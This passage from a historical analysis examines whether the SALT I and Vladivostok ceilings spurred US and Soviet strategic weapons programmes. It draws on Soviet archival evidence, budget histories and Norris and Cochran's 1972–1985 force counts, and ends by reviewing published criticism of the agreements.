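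The Soviet evidence also helps explain why silo construction was falling before the 1972 freeze. The CIA reported in October 1972 that the large ICBM programmes of the 1960s had "run their course", and that deployment of the heavy SS-9 had stopped in 1970. Podvig dates the development of the next generation to 1969 and 1970, and two of its three missiles, the SS-17 and SS-18, used modified versions of existing silos. The Soviets were therefore already shifting from building more silos to building better missiles when they accepted the freeze. The SS-19 is a possible exception, because it needed new silos. Kissinger believed that digging new silos would be cheaper than converting old ones, so if there had been no freeze, the Soviets might have added SS-19s while keeping their older missiles.

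### How far to trust the Soviet sources

Much of Podvig's evidence comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a missile designer who joined the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee in 1974. Kataev copied official documents and kept detailed technical notes on weapons and negotiations for nearly two decades. The journalist David Hoffman, who arranged for half the collection to leave Russia, cautioned that the papers "aren't comprehensive or systematic" and that some are fragments or drafts (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Kataev Archive*, 2009).

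Kataev also reached Moscow after the "small civil war" ended. Podvig relied on later Russian histories and 2002 interviews with two former officials for his account of the debate. The figure for planned warheads comes from a document in Kataev's papers and one of those interviews. This is much better evidence than an American projection, but it is not the text of a decision by the Soviet leadership.

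In the early 1990s, BDM, a Pentagon contractor, conducted a larger set of interviews with former Soviet generals, designers and officials. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the resulting study in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Several interviewees said the defence industry determined the number of weapons more than the military did. Factories delivered more missiles than the armed services had asked for, and design bureaus competed to build different missiles for the same job. When some officials proposed reductions, industry representatives objected that workers would lose their jobs.

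Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not persuaded that industry had so much influence. The interviewees were recalling events from up to 25 years earlier, and generals had an interest in blaming the factories for an expensive buildup. Kataev was one of those interviewed, so the study and his papers are not fully independent of each other. The interviews also give a less orderly picture than Podvig's plan. General Adrian Danilevich, for example, recalled that the Soviets sought superiority in ICBM numbers because they believed the United States was trying to stay ahead.

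If the industrialists were as powerful as the interviewees said, the ceilings may have mattered more than the planning figures suggest. Podvig himself blames the buildup on the inertia of the defence industry and the lack of any way to contain it. Factories that keep producing because nobody stops them will exceed the plan, and a treaty gives political leaders a reason to stop them. The CIA noted in 1972 that the Council of Ministers had formally ordered compliance with the SALT agreements. That order could have stopped unplanned construction, particularly of submarines, that the yards would otherwise have continued, but there is no document showing that it did.

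The clearest case Podvig found of arms control possibly stopping a Soviet weapon concerned the number of warheads per missile, which neither of the disputed ceilings covered. Before SALT II, Soviet designers considered putting as many as 38 warheads on the SS-18, which then carried up to ten, and 18 on the SS-19, which carried up to six. With 38 on each of its 308 heavy missiles, the Soviet Union would have had 11,704 warheads on those missiles alone, without exceeding any limit agreed at Vladivostok. SALT II, signed in 1979, prohibited this by freezing the number of warheads on existing types of ICBM. Podvig cautions that the designers may have dropped the idea because missiles with so many small warheads were impractical.

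## Hearings and budgets on whether the ceilings promoted new weapons

The most serious charge against the two agreements is that they caused the United States to buy weapons it would otherwise have bought later or not at all. Officials cited SALT when they asked Congress for money, but they had wanted many of the same weapons for years, so their speeches alone do not show that SALT was the reason. Comparing their plans and budget requests before and after each agreement is a better test.

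### What the Joint Chiefs asked for in 1972

On 25 May 1972, the day before the SALT I signing, the White House pressed the Joint Chiefs of Staff to accept the terms on submarines. The Chiefs answered that they preferred stricter terms but would "acquiesce provided we accelerate our on-going offensive programs" and improve existing weapons. General Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, asked for more supportive wording. The official history *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1969–1972* (Poole, 2013) describes a conference call in which the Chiefs considered "concur", "endorse" and "consent" before settling on "in accord". They kept the condition that offensive programs be accelerated.

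A week later they asked Defense Secretary Melvin Laird for "assurances" that the government would watch Soviet compliance closely, modernize American forces and pursue vigorous research. In particular, they wanted full support for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, faster design work on a cruise missile for submarines, and missile defences around Washington, which the ABM Treaty allowed. They warned that without these assurances, further talks on offensive weapons would endanger national security. Admiral Moorer repeated this position to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

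Laird asked Congress for $168 million to pay for the assurances. On 6 June he told reporters that he could not support the agreements if Congress refused to fund the new submarine and other offensive weapons. Nixon thought this too threatening. According to the State Department's *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President's Assistant*, he told Secretary of State William Rogers that he favoured both Trident and the B-1 but "wouldn't link it". Rogers worried that Senator Jackson might delay approval of the agreements until he saw the defence budget. They decided that Rogers should tell the Senate that the agreements and the weapons were separately justified.

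The missile defences around Washington show how a government could treat a treaty limit as a level to build up to. Nixon reminded Rogers that he had never wanted to build them. Kissinger called negotiating for them a "major mistake", made because Laird had guaranteed in writing that Congress would approve the money. Nixon nevertheless told congressional leaders that he wanted the site. He said the United States had negotiated for the right to build it and would send "the wrong signal to the Russians" if it did not. Congress refused to fund the site, and it was never built.

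The same conversation also casts doubt on Nixon's claim to Brezhnev in Moscow that he had stopped an accelerated submarine programme because of the talks. In June he told Rogers that there was no such programme because the Chiefs were "flatly against" it. He added that Congress would not have paid for a large increase in offensive weapons anyway, so the United States was giving nothing away. If that was right, the limits on American launchers prevented very little.

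The Chiefs' condition did not produce a quick expansion. In their last recommendations before the agreement, dated 17 May 1972, they proposed having 420 Minuteman IIIs, 144 Polaris missiles and 336 Poseidons available in mid-1974. The programme the administration put before Congress after the agreement had the same numbers of missiles and 82 fewer B-52s. Two years is a short time in missile procurement, but there was little sign of a rush to test new missiles either. Within a year of the signing, Moorer told the National Security Council that the United States had tested no new missiles since May 1972, according to the State Department minutes. The Soviet Union had begun testing two new ICBMs in that time.

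Poole concludes that American force planning from 1969 to 1972 showed far more continuity than change. But in the next volume, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1973–1976*, he writes that the Interim Agreement stopped one aspect of the arms race but "probably spurred another". He does not name a weapon that it spurred, and the most obvious candidate, the American MIRV programme, was already well under way.

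### Weapons bought as bargaining chips

A bargaining chip is a weapon that a government buys or keeps to have something to give up in negotiations. Its supporters argue that if Congress cancels the weapon now, the other side will give up nothing in return. This can persuade legislators who think the weapon is useless. But the threat to deploy it has to be credible, so the government usually has to spend money on it. The weapon may also gain supporters who don't want to trade it away.

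The Safeguard missile-defence system was the clearest example of a weapon promoted as a bargaining chip. In December 1969 Kissinger told the Pentagon that Nixon wanted to expand it "if only for bargaining effect". The administration asked Congress for $1.45 billion for Safeguard in one year and $1.278 billion in the next. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* reported that the four-site version tended to win support only as a bargaining chip. The United States traded most of the system away in the ABM Treaty, which allowed two sites; the Joint Chiefs of Staff had recommended twelve. The United States completed one site, which Congress ordered closed in 1975.

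The talks also protected weapons that the administration might otherwise have cut. In 1970 it faced a deficit of more than $20 billion, but that September Nixon ordered that strategic programmes for the coming fiscal year show "no visible reductions" until the talks were resolved. The main cut, $3 billion, came from conventional forces. Kissinger had discussed keeping all the bombers that the Soviets could see while cutting the number of crews. This is good evidence that negotiating kept the American force larger than it would otherwise have been, at least for a time. It does not show that a high ceiling promotes weapons, because the cause was the prospect of an agreement.

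The bargaining-chip argument continued after SALT I was signed, because the two governments immediately began preparing for SALT II. The Trident submarine became its main test. The administration requested $1.7 billion for the submarine for fiscal 1974, which began in July 1973. Senator Thomas McIntyre, a New Hampshire Democrat, wanted to cut $885 million and delay the first submarine by two years. He pointed out that the Navy could put the new Trident missile in its existing submarines far more cheaply. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the head of the Navy, replied that this would not add any missiles, and that only the new submarines and their additional missiles would put pressure on Moscow in the SALT II talks.

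The votes on McIntyre's cut were close, according to *Funding the Schlesinger Doctrine*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the cut by 8 to 7. It reversed itself by the same margin two days later, after Zumwalt reached Senator Barry Goldwater on a fishing trip and learned that a colleague had miscast Goldwater's proxy vote. The full Senate then rejected the cut by 49 to 47. Congress eventually appropriated $1.26 billion, enough to start the first submarine on schedule but not to build the later ones as fast as the Navy wanted.

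The margin was two votes, so Zumwalt's argument about SALT could have been decisive, but so could several others. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who headed the Navy's reactor programme, had personally convinced Goldwater that Trident was necessary, and he warned the Senate about the growing Soviet navy. McIntyre also had an answer to the bargaining-chip argument, since he was proposing only to delay Trident and American negotiators would still have it to trade.

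They never traded Trident away. Schlesinger, who became defence secretary in 1973, at first doubted the submarines were worth their cost. But he later recalled that Trident "had become the symbol" of American strength and that by then it was "too late" to oppose it. A weapon can thus outlast the negotiation that helped get it funded, which is the strongest reason to think that arms talks can increase arms.

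### The budget argument after Vladivostok

Hours after telling his advisers on 2 December 1974 that they had to fight for forces at the agreed level, Ford went further in public. When a reporter asked whether he would stay below the new ceiling or try to reach it, he said he would stay below it, but that "we do have an obligation to stay up to that ceiling", according to the White House's *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States* (1974). He promised a budget that would keep American forces at that level or aim for it. The accord set 2,400 and 1,320 as maximums and did not oblige either side to reach them.

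Military officers had treated a ceiling as a target before. In October 1972 the Joint Chiefs discussed equal ceilings of between 2,200 and 2,500, when the United States planned to have 2,146 missiles and bombers. General Creighton Abrams, the head of the Army, preferred 2,200. According to Poole, he objected that 2,500 would require a major American buildup when conventional forces needed improvement. Abrams seems to have assumed that the United States would have to build up to the ceiling, though the ceiling itself would not have required it. Ford later used the same assumption to argue for a larger budget.

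After the summit, General George Brown, who had succeeded Moorer as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, publicly called the accord a first step towards reductions and said that in the meantime the country must "ensure the adequacy of our strategic arsenal" within the agreed limits. *U.S. view of Vladivostok* (1974), a wire report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, took this to mean that he favoured a buildup, but his words were vaguer than that and he did not elaborate.

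At a press conference on 7 December, Kissinger said that if Congress sent the accord back for renegotiation, it should also vote up to $10 billion for new weapons, to give Moscow a reason to accept lower limits. NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear treaty support sought* reported the figure. He had made much the same argument to the National Security Council in October, without giving a price. This was the bargaining-chip argument again, now used to defend a high ceiling. Kissinger wanted Congress to approve the accord, so he had reason to make the alternative look expensive. A government could later trade away weapons bought as bargaining chips, as with Safeguard, but it might also keep them, as with Trident.

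Ford also said that the accord would not increase spending. He accepted a reporter's figure of about $18 billion a year for strategic forces and predicted that the cost would stay roughly the same, apart from inflation, even as Trident and the B-1 entered service. He said that spending would have had to rise substantially without the accord. The savings he claimed were therefore relative to what the United States would have spent in an arms race, and did not require cutting the existing budget.

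The promises of level spending and of forces "up to" a ceiling about 400 above the plan were nearly compatible, because keeping old weapons was cheap. Even the extra billion dollars a year that Schlesinger had estimated for a force of 2,600 was only about 6 percent of $18 billion.

The budget discussion on 2 December does not show that the ceiling had created a new demand for money. Schlesinger's request for $94.6 billion was a little above the roughly $93 billion that Ford thought the budget office wanted, and Schlesinger thought the budget director had already agreed to $94 billion. He attributed the remaining problem to inflation, which had left weapons purchases underfunded. Kissinger's fear that Moscow would stall the treaty gave the administration another argument for the budget Schlesinger was already seeking.

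### What happened to each programme

Neither agreement created any of the major weapons in dispute. The best-supported effects are that the SALT talks protected existing programmes from cuts and that SALT I sped up a cruise missile programme.

| Programme | Before SALT I | After SALT I | After Vladivostok | Best-supported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trident | Chiefs recommended 8 submarines by mid-1981 | Pentagon planned 2 by mid-1979 | Chiefs slowed missile modernization | Talks protected it from cuts |
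| B-1 | Chiefs recommended 135 by mid-1981 | Pentagon planned 30 by mid-1979 | Rumsfeld approved production in 1976; Carter cancelled it in 1977 | Little or none |
| MX | Chiefs wanted it by fiscal 1977 | Chiefs wanted it by fiscal 1982 | Pentagon planned it for December 1982 | Little or none |
| Submarine cruise missile | Early design work | Pentagon approved development | No clear change | SALT I sped it up |

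Trident's schedule did accelerate, but mostly before SALT I. Late in 1971 the Pentagon planned to delay the first submarine until fiscal 1984. By 17 May 1972 the Chiefs were recommending eight submarines by mid-1981, and a few days later Brezhnev complained to Nixon about the programme. The talks may have contributed, since Nixon had complained to Kissinger in 1971 that nobody was proposing new strategic weapons, "something that we can negotiate with". But in 1970 the Chiefs had asked for the first Trident by fiscal 1978, so the faster schedule also brought the programme closer to their original request.

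Vladivostok did not speed up Trident again. In February 1974, nine months before the summit, Schlesinger had cut the planned building rate from three submarines a year to two to appease the programme's critics in Congress. His August 1975 list of measures to take without a treaty included two extra Tridents, which suggests he thought the country would need more of them if there were no treaty.

The timing of the B-1 bomber's budget increase could wrongly suggest that Vladivostok caused it. The Air Force had studied such a bomber since the early 1960s, and development began in 1969. Congress provided $448 million for it in fiscal 1974 and $445 million in fiscal 1975. In January 1975, less than two months after Vladivostok, Schlesinger approved $749 million for the following year. But the Pentagon had told Congress early in 1974 that it could decide on production in late 1976, so spending would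 probably have risen anyway as that date approached. The estimated price of each aircraft also rose, from about $40 million in 1973 to $61.5 million in 1974. In December 1974, just after the summit, Schlesinger ordered the Air Force to study alternatives to the B-1.

Schlesinger had linked the B-1 to SALT a month before Vladivostok, when he said at the first prototype's rollout that the limits in SALT I created "a powerful incentive to achieve high unit performance" in the weapons that each side could still have. A treaty can create that incentive when it limits the number of weapons but not their quality. SALT I did not limit bombers, so it gave the Air Force no reason to prefer a few excellent bombers to many ordinary ones. The B-1's cost was a more direct reason to buy fewer. Carter cancelled the B-1 in June 1977 and chose to put cruise missiles on B-52s instead, even though the Vladivostok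 ceiling left room for the new bomber.

The planned deployment date for the MX, which the Chiefs first called the Advanced ICBM, kept slipping. In 1970 they wanted the first missiles in service by fiscal 1977. After SALT I they wanted them by fiscal 1982, and in August 1976 the Pentagon set a date of December 1982. Disagreements among the services caused some of the delay. In December 1971, for example, the heads of the Army and the Navy both opposed any commitment to deploy the missile. There is no sign in these dates that either agreement sped up the MX.

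The submarine cruise missile is the critics' best evidence. The Chiefs asked for faster work on it a week after SALT I was signed, as one of the conditions for their support. By September 1972 the Pentagon had approved its development. SALT I did not limit cruise missiles, so the military had a new reason to invest in them. But the Navy had already begun to study the idea, so SALT I accelerated the programme rather than creating it.

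A new warhead for the Minuteman III shows why officials' references to SALT need checking. Soon after SALT I, Pentagon officials suggested developing a more powerful warhead for the missile. But Schlesinger funded one, the Mark 12A, in January 1974 mainly to be able to destroy Soviet missile silos in limited strikes. In June the Senate voted 49 to 37 against McIntyre's proposal to block the money unless the president certified that the SALT II talks had failed to control MIRVs. Two years later Donald Rumsfeld, Schlesinger's successor, postponed production and told Congress that this was "a demonstration of U.S. restraint" in the talks, but he admitted privately that he had wanted to avoid another fight with Congress before the presidential election. Ford approved production that April after pressure from the House.

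The Chiefs' plans for MIRVs are the best evidence against the charge that Vladivostok caused expansion. Their long-range plan of December 1974, which they had largely prepared before the summit, called for 1,710 missiles with MIRVs by mid-1984, 390 more than the new ceiling allowed. That plan reflected what the Chiefs wanted more than what the government intended to buy, and the planning papers for the summit had assumed only 1,286. In May 1975, in a plan drawn up to fit a budget, the Chiefs proposed slowing missile modernization at almost every point. They also proposed retiring every Polaris submarine by June 1984 to stay within the Vladivostok ceilings. Their next long-range plan, in December 1975, put MIRVs on considerably fewer missiles than the 1974 plan had, and Poole attributes the reduction to the accord.

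## Force counts from 1972 to 1985

Between 1972 and the end of 1985, when SALT II was due to expire, the number of American missiles and bombers fell, and the Soviet number rose by about 15 percent. Over the same period, American warheads increased by half and Soviet warheads almost quadrupled.

These figures come from Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1990). They worked at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and took most of their year-end counts from US government documents. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) uses a later edition of the same series for its charts.

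| End of year | Side | ICBMs | SLBMs | Bombers | Missiles and bombers | Missiles with MIRVs | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | United States | 1,054 | 656 | 457 | 2,167 | 492 | 7,873 |
| 1972 | Soviet Union | 1,547 | 503 | 157 | 2,207 | 0 | 2,573 |
| 1974 | United States | 1,054 | 656 | 396 | 2,106 | 802 | 9,587 |
| 1974 | Soviet Union | 1,587 | 679 | 157 | 2,423 | 0 | 2,795 |
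| 1979 | United States | 1,054 | 656 | 376 | 2,086 | 1,046 | 10,800 |
| 1979 | Soviet Union | 1,398 | 993 | 157 | 2,548 | 648 | 6,571 |
| 1985 | United States | 1,020 | 648 | 297 | 1,965 | 1,198 | 11,974 |
| 1985 | Soviet Union | 1,398 | 980 | 160 | 2,538 | 1,118 | 10,012 |

### How well the counts agree

The launcher figures are reliable. When Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, each side declared its forces, and the table fits those declarations once we allow for different counting rules. For example, Moscow declared 950 SLBM launchers and the table has 993, but 42 of those held old missiles on diesel-powered submarines, which the treaty did not count. Without them the total is 951.

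Moscow also declared 752 launchers for missiles with MIRVs, about 100 more than the table shows. Under the treaty's type rule, a silo counted against the MIRV limit even if its missile had a single warhead. Norris and Cochran list 116 such silos at the end of 1979, and including these silos brings their MIRV launcher total to 764.

The American bomber figures differ most. Washington declared 573 heavy bombers, but the table lists only 376. Norris and Cochran leave out several hundred B-52s stored in Arizona, which the treaty counted, and include 60 of the smaller FB-111s, which were outside the treaty's count.

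Warhead figures are much less certain, because they depend on assumptions about what each missile or bomber carried. The Pentagon's published estimates were always lower than Norris and Cochran's. The Pentagon gave 5,700 American and 2,500 Soviet warheads for mid-1972, and 9,000 and 7,000 for January 1981. Norris and Cochran give 10,608 and 7,480 for the end of 1980. They attribute part of the difference to the Pentagon's reluctance to reveal how many weapons its bombers would carry in a war.

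In *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, Norris and Cochran (1997) assumed that each SS-N-18, a Soviet submarine missile, carried three warheads, where they had earlier assumed seven. The Soviet Union had 224 of these missiles in 1985, so this change alone removed 896 warheads from the count. Other revisions almost offset it, and the Soviet total for 1985 fell only from 10,012 to 9,997.

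### New missiles in a fixed number of silos

The Soviet Union put more warheads on its ICBMs without increasing the number of missiles. Podvig's table, drawn from Kataev's papers, omits the oldest missiles, the SS-7s and SS-8s. It lists 1,166 newer ICBMs in 1974, when many silos were probably empty while being converted, and 1,416 from 1976 to 1979. From 1980 the total stayed at about 1,398.

Within that nearly constant total, the Soviets replaced most of their single-warhead missiles. They had 955 of the original SS-11s in 1972 and 210 in 1978. By 1978–79, almost 500 Soviet ICBMs had MIRVs, carrying more than 3,000 warheads.

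The small drop after 1979 came from 18 orbital missiles, designed to send a warhead part of the way around the Earth before bringing it down. SALT II banned them and required the Soviet Union to dismantle 12 of their launchers. Podvig's table lists all 18 missiles for 1979 and none for 1980. Moscow may have carried out part of the unratified treaty, or Soviet officials may only have stopped listing the missiles.

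### Totals compared with 2,400 and 2,250

Ford had said that the United States had an obligation to stay up to the ceiling of 2,400, but neither he nor his successors did so. In 1979 the United States declared 2,283 missiles and bombers, including stored B-52s. In 1985 it had 1,909, excluding FB-111s, which was 67 fewer than the 1,976 that Kissinger had described as the plan in 1974 and nearly 500 below the ceiling. The high ceiling therefore did not lead the United States to increase its total, which critics had feared it would, and it did not require any cuts.

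The Soviet Union was above the ceiling. The June 1979 declarations, which The American Presidency Project reproduces with the treaty, show how many missiles and bombers each side would have had to remove.

| Declared in June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Removals needed to reach 2,400 | 0 | 104 |
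| Removals needed to reach 2,250 | 33 | 254 |

The Soviet Union would have had to make the first 104 removals within six months of the treaty's entry into force. Both sides would then have had to reach 2,250 by the end of 1981. The United States could have made all 33 of its removals from B-52s in storage. The 2,250 limit therefore required real reductions, but almost entirely on the Soviet side.

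Those reductions never became due, because the treaty never entered into force. In 1985 the Soviet Union still had about 2,500 missiles and bombers as counted under the treaty's rules, almost exactly Kissinger's 1974 working estimate of its plans. The Soviet force had stopped growing, but at the level Moscow declared in 1979 rather than at either ceiling. According to Atomic Archive, Reagan declared in 1984 and 1985 that Moscow had broken its promise to observe SALT II.

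### The MIRV limits

In 1985 the United States was 122 missiles below the Vladivostok limit of 1,320, and the Soviet Union was 202 below it. Within that limit, SALT II allowed each side no more than 1,200 missiles with MIRVs, of which no more than 820 could be ICBMs. At the end of 1985 the United States had 1,198 missiles with MIRVs, two below the first SALT II limit, and the Soviet Union had 818 ICBMs of types with MIRVs, two below the second.

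There is direct evidence that the limit affected American forces. In June 1985 the White House announced that it would dismantle a missile submarine to stay within SALT II's MIRV ceiling, and in September the Navy deactivated the *Sam Rayburn*, which had 16 launchers. If the Navy had kept it in service while adding its new Tridents, the United States would have had 1,214 missiles with MIRVs, 14 over the ceiling. The effect was small, however, because at ten warheads a missile the *Sam Rayburn* carried about 160 warheads, just over 1 percent of the American total.

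The Soviet figure of 818 is harder to interpret. It is more likely that the negotiators set the limit of 820 to fit an existing Soviet programme than that the limit made Soviet leaders stop at 818. The Soviet ICBM force of 1985 had 6,420 warheads, within the 6,200 to 6,500 that Podvig believes Moscow had planned years before it signed SALT II. If the negotiators did fit the limit to the programme, it left almost no room above the planned force and cut almost nothing from it.

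### The launchers that the Soviet Union withdrew

The Soviet Union withdrew several hundred older launchers during these years, which is the best evidence in the force counts that the ceilings had some effect. Under the 1972 Protocol, it had to give up an old launcher for each submarine launcher above 740. Norris and Cochran's figures, excluding the old missiles on diesel submarines, show the Soviet Union passing 740 submarine launchers during 1976. At the end of 1975 it still had all 209 of its SS-7s and SS-8s. It withdrew 48 in 1976, 74 in 1977 and the last 87 in 1978. By then it had 954 submarine launchers, 214 above the 740 baseline.

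These missiles were obsolete, and the Soviets would have retired them eventually. The US Air Force took its early ICBMs, the Atlas and the Titan I, off alert in 1964 and 1965 without any treaty. But the Soviets kept theirs for more than a decade and then withdrew them as their submarine programme progressed, so the agreement probably determined when they were retired. It may also have kept some in service longer, because the Soviets could trade an old missile for a new submarine launcher only if they still had it.

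The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union 62 modern missile submarines. The types in Norris and Cochran's tables add up to exactly 62 at the end of every year from 1978 through 1985 except 1981, when the total was 65. Between 1978 and 1985 the Soviets added ten new submarines and withdrew ten older Y-class submarines, which had 160 launchers. The limit of 62 had expired in October 1977 and SALT II did not renew it, but the Soviets apparently kept observing it.

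Even the oldest Y-class boats, which entered service in the late 1960s, had served for less than two decades. The US Navy kept its first missile submarines, which dated from 1960, for about 20 years. A navy with no limit on its submarines might still have retired some Y-class boats because they were noisy, unreliable or expensive to run, but it would have been less likely to retire exactly one for each new boat.

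Some withdrawals barely reduced Soviet strength. According to Podvig's table, the last 100 of the original SS-11s had no warheads from 1980 onwards, though they still counted as 100 ICBMs. By his count, the Soviets removed them in 1985 and deployed 99 SS-25s, a new mobile missile with one warhead. Norris and Cochran, working from American estimates, count 45 SS-11s removed and 45 SS-25s deployed that year. The total stayed within the limit by either count, but if Podvig's documents are right, the exchange gave the Soviet Union 99 more armed missiles.

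### Warheads per launcher

Dividing warheads by missiles and bombers shows how growth shifted from the unit that the agreements counted to one that they did not.

| Warheads per missile or bomber | 1972 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,873 ÷ 2,167 = 3.6 | 11,974 ÷ 1,965 = 6.1 |
| Soviet Union | 2,573 ÷ 2,207 = 1.2 | 10,012 ÷ 2,538 = 3.9 |

The Soviet Union added 331 missiles and bombers between 1972 and 1985. At its 1972 average of warheads per missile or bomber, they would have carried about 390 warheads. The Soviet Union actually added 7,439 warheads, about 95 percent of them by putting more on each missile or bomber. The United States reduced its missiles and bombers by 202. At its 1972 average it would have lost about 730 warheads, but it gained 4,101.

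The ratios include bombers, whose loads Norris and Cochran could only estimate. Without bombers, the ratios still rose, from 2.4 to 4.7 warheads per missile for the United States and from about 1 to 3.9 for the Soviet Union. For Soviet ICBMs, whose silos the agreement froze in 1972, the ratio rose from 1 to 4.6 while the number of missiles fell by 149.

So the critics were right that capping launchers did not limit the growth of the arsenals. But both sides had begun developing missiles with MIRVs before SALT I, so the cap did not start that growth. American warheads rose from 5,239 at the end of 1970 to 10,090 at the end of 1975, mostly through the Minuteman III and Poseidon programmes, while the Soviet increase came almost entirely after Vladivostok.

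### What the counts leave open

The Soviet Union had exactly 62 modern submarines, which could mean that the ceiling cut a larger programme short or that it encouraged Moscow to build up to it. The one-for-one withdrawals show that the limit restrained the Soviet navy after 1978, but not how many submarines it would have had without the 1972 limit. A public announcement gives the reason in the case of the *Sam Rayburn*, but there is no comparable Soviet document for the Y-class boats.

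The American total was well under 2,400 throughout, so the ceiling did not directly limit it. Defenders of SALT could still argue that the United States would have kept more old bombers or bought more missiles if the Soviet Union had continued to expand. The counts do not rule this out, because they show only the American response to a Soviet force that had levelled off.

Reagan abandoned the limits in May 1986. By the end of 1989, the American launcher total had fallen from 1,965 to 1,903 and the Soviet total from 2,538 to 2,467, while warheads had continued to increase, to 12,477 and 11,320. The fall in launchers suggests that neither government was eager to build many more by then, and is partial evidence that the limits had not been holding back a large buildup.

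These counts are weaker evidence about the 1970s. Reagan had promised that the United States would not deploy more missiles and bombers than the Soviet Union, and the two governments were negotiating reductions. Three and a half years was also a short time to expand a strategic force. Congress funded the first Trident submarine in the fiscal 1974 budget, but it did not go on patrol until the early 1980s.

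## Published criticism, replies and the theory of shallow agreements

Most of the published criticism of the ceilings dates from 1972 to 1985, before anyone could check predictions against the final force counts. *Arms Control With and Without Agreements*, an essay from the 1980s, observes that conservatives and liberals both thought arms control had failed, conservatives because it had not reduced the Soviet buildup and liberals because it had not ended a wasteful arms race.

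### The charge that ceilings authorized a buildup

Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official, favoured arms control but thought SALT was making the problem worse. In *The Politics of Achieving Meaningful Arms Control* (1977), he wrote that the Vladivostok limit of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs "only served as an authorization" for the Soviet programme, because the Soviet Union had not yet deployed any such missiles.

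His best evidence that a limit can speed up the activity it restricts came from a different treaty. In July 1974 the two governments agreed to ban nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, but only from 31 March 1976. The United States had conducted three such tests in the previous three years, and it conducted 15 in the 20 months before the ban took effect. However, the testers were rushing to beat a deadline. The Vladivostok ceilings created no such deadline, and by 1985 neither side had built up to the limit of 1,320.

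In *Vladivostok and Beyond*, the legal scholars Firmage and Henry calculated that the accord would allow the Soviet Union to go from about 1,410 warheads on its land-based missiles to 6,700 or more by 1985. The actual number that year was 6,420. They were right about what the accord allowed, but Podvig's evidence suggests that Moscow had planned a force of about that size anyway.

In *Reflections: The SALT Process* (1979), Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, explained how a high ceiling might cause a buildup. Suppose the Soviet Union were building a fleet in the Caribbean. As long as the president objected to it, he could tell his own admirals to leave foreign policy to him. Once he had formally accepted the fleet, he could hardly refuse them more ships, because he would seem to prefer the other side's military to his own. By this reasoning, a president who accepts a Soviet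 buildup in a treaty has to approve more American weapons as well.

The Joint Chiefs' conditions for supporting SALT I and President Carter's handling of SALT II both fit this account. Carter told Congress that one advantage of the treaty was that it would let the MX missile go ahead. That September he announced plans for 200 of them, with ten warheads each. The Federation of American Scientists, which Moynihan quotes, said SALT had "induced" the decision. But the Chiefs had wanted such a missile since 1970, and Congress later limited the deployment to 50 missiles. The treaty gave Carter a reason to approve the MX when he did, but it did not guarantee that all 2,000 planned warheads would be deployed.

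Moynihan also predicted that each side would have about 12,000 warheads by 1985. By Norris and Cochran's counts, his figure was almost exactly right for the United States and about 2,000 too high for the Soviet Union. He acknowledged that the numbers might have grown faster or more slowly without the treaties, so the accuracy of his forecast does not show that SALT caused the growth.

Thomas Schelling, a founder of arms control theory, published "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" in *Foreign Affairs* in the winter of 1985–86. He wrote that "it often looks as if" the negotiations were driving the arms race (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?*, 2013). But he did not want lower ceilings, because he thought nobody had given a convincing reason, other than cost, for preferring fewer weapons. He complained that negotiators had become preoccupied with the number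 of weapons instead of their character.

Schelling wanted both sides to have weapons that could survive an attack but could not destroy the other side's weapons in a first strike. By that standard, a missile submarine hidden at sea is a good weapon, and a vulnerable silo holding a missile with ten accurate warheads is a bad one. A submarine launch tube and a silo counted the same under the ceiling of 2,400, as they would under a ceiling of 1,800. Michael Krepon, who wrote the blog post, replied that numbers still matter because they show whether countries are moving in a safer direction.

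### A ceiling as insurance against the worst case

Defenders of the ceilings replied that a high limit on a rival's forces is useful even if the rival probably would not have exceeded it. Military planners also prepare for unlikely cases, and a ceiling that the rival obeys rules out the most extreme ones. Carde (1984) concluded in *Counterforce Deadlock*, a study written at the US Army War College, that ruling out these cases was a main purpose of SALT. Each side wanted to cap the other's forces partly to simplify its own budget planning.

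For example, suppose planners think there is an 80 percent chance that a rival will stop at 2,300 missiles and bombers and a 20 percent chance that it will build 3,000. A ceiling of 2,400 makes no difference in the likely case. On average it prevents only 120 missiles and bombers (20 percent of 600). But planners who prepare for the worst case can plan for 600 fewer.

The record allows a partial test of this reply. After Vladivostok, the top of the range that American analysts projected for Soviet ICBM warheads fell from about 14,000 to 9,000, while the bottom fell by only 500. This is consistent with the accord having ruled out the worst cases. But analysts had also begun to see the new Soviet missiles deployed, so better information could explain much of the change. And because the accord limited missiles but not the number of warheads on each, it could not have ruled out 14,000 warheads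 by itself.

### The charge that ceilings fixed a Soviet advantage

Conservative critics thought the ceilings made a growing Soviet threat look acceptable. William Van Cleave, a political scientist who had advised the American delegation, told senators in July 1972 that the United States was giving an adverse balance "our stamp of approval". *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems* (Van Cleave, 1972) pointed out that each side had about 1,040 ICBMs when the talks opened in 1969. The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union more than 1,600. This comparison overstates what the Americans lost by waiting, because a freeze in 1969 under the same rule would also have let the Soviet Union finish the launchers it was building.

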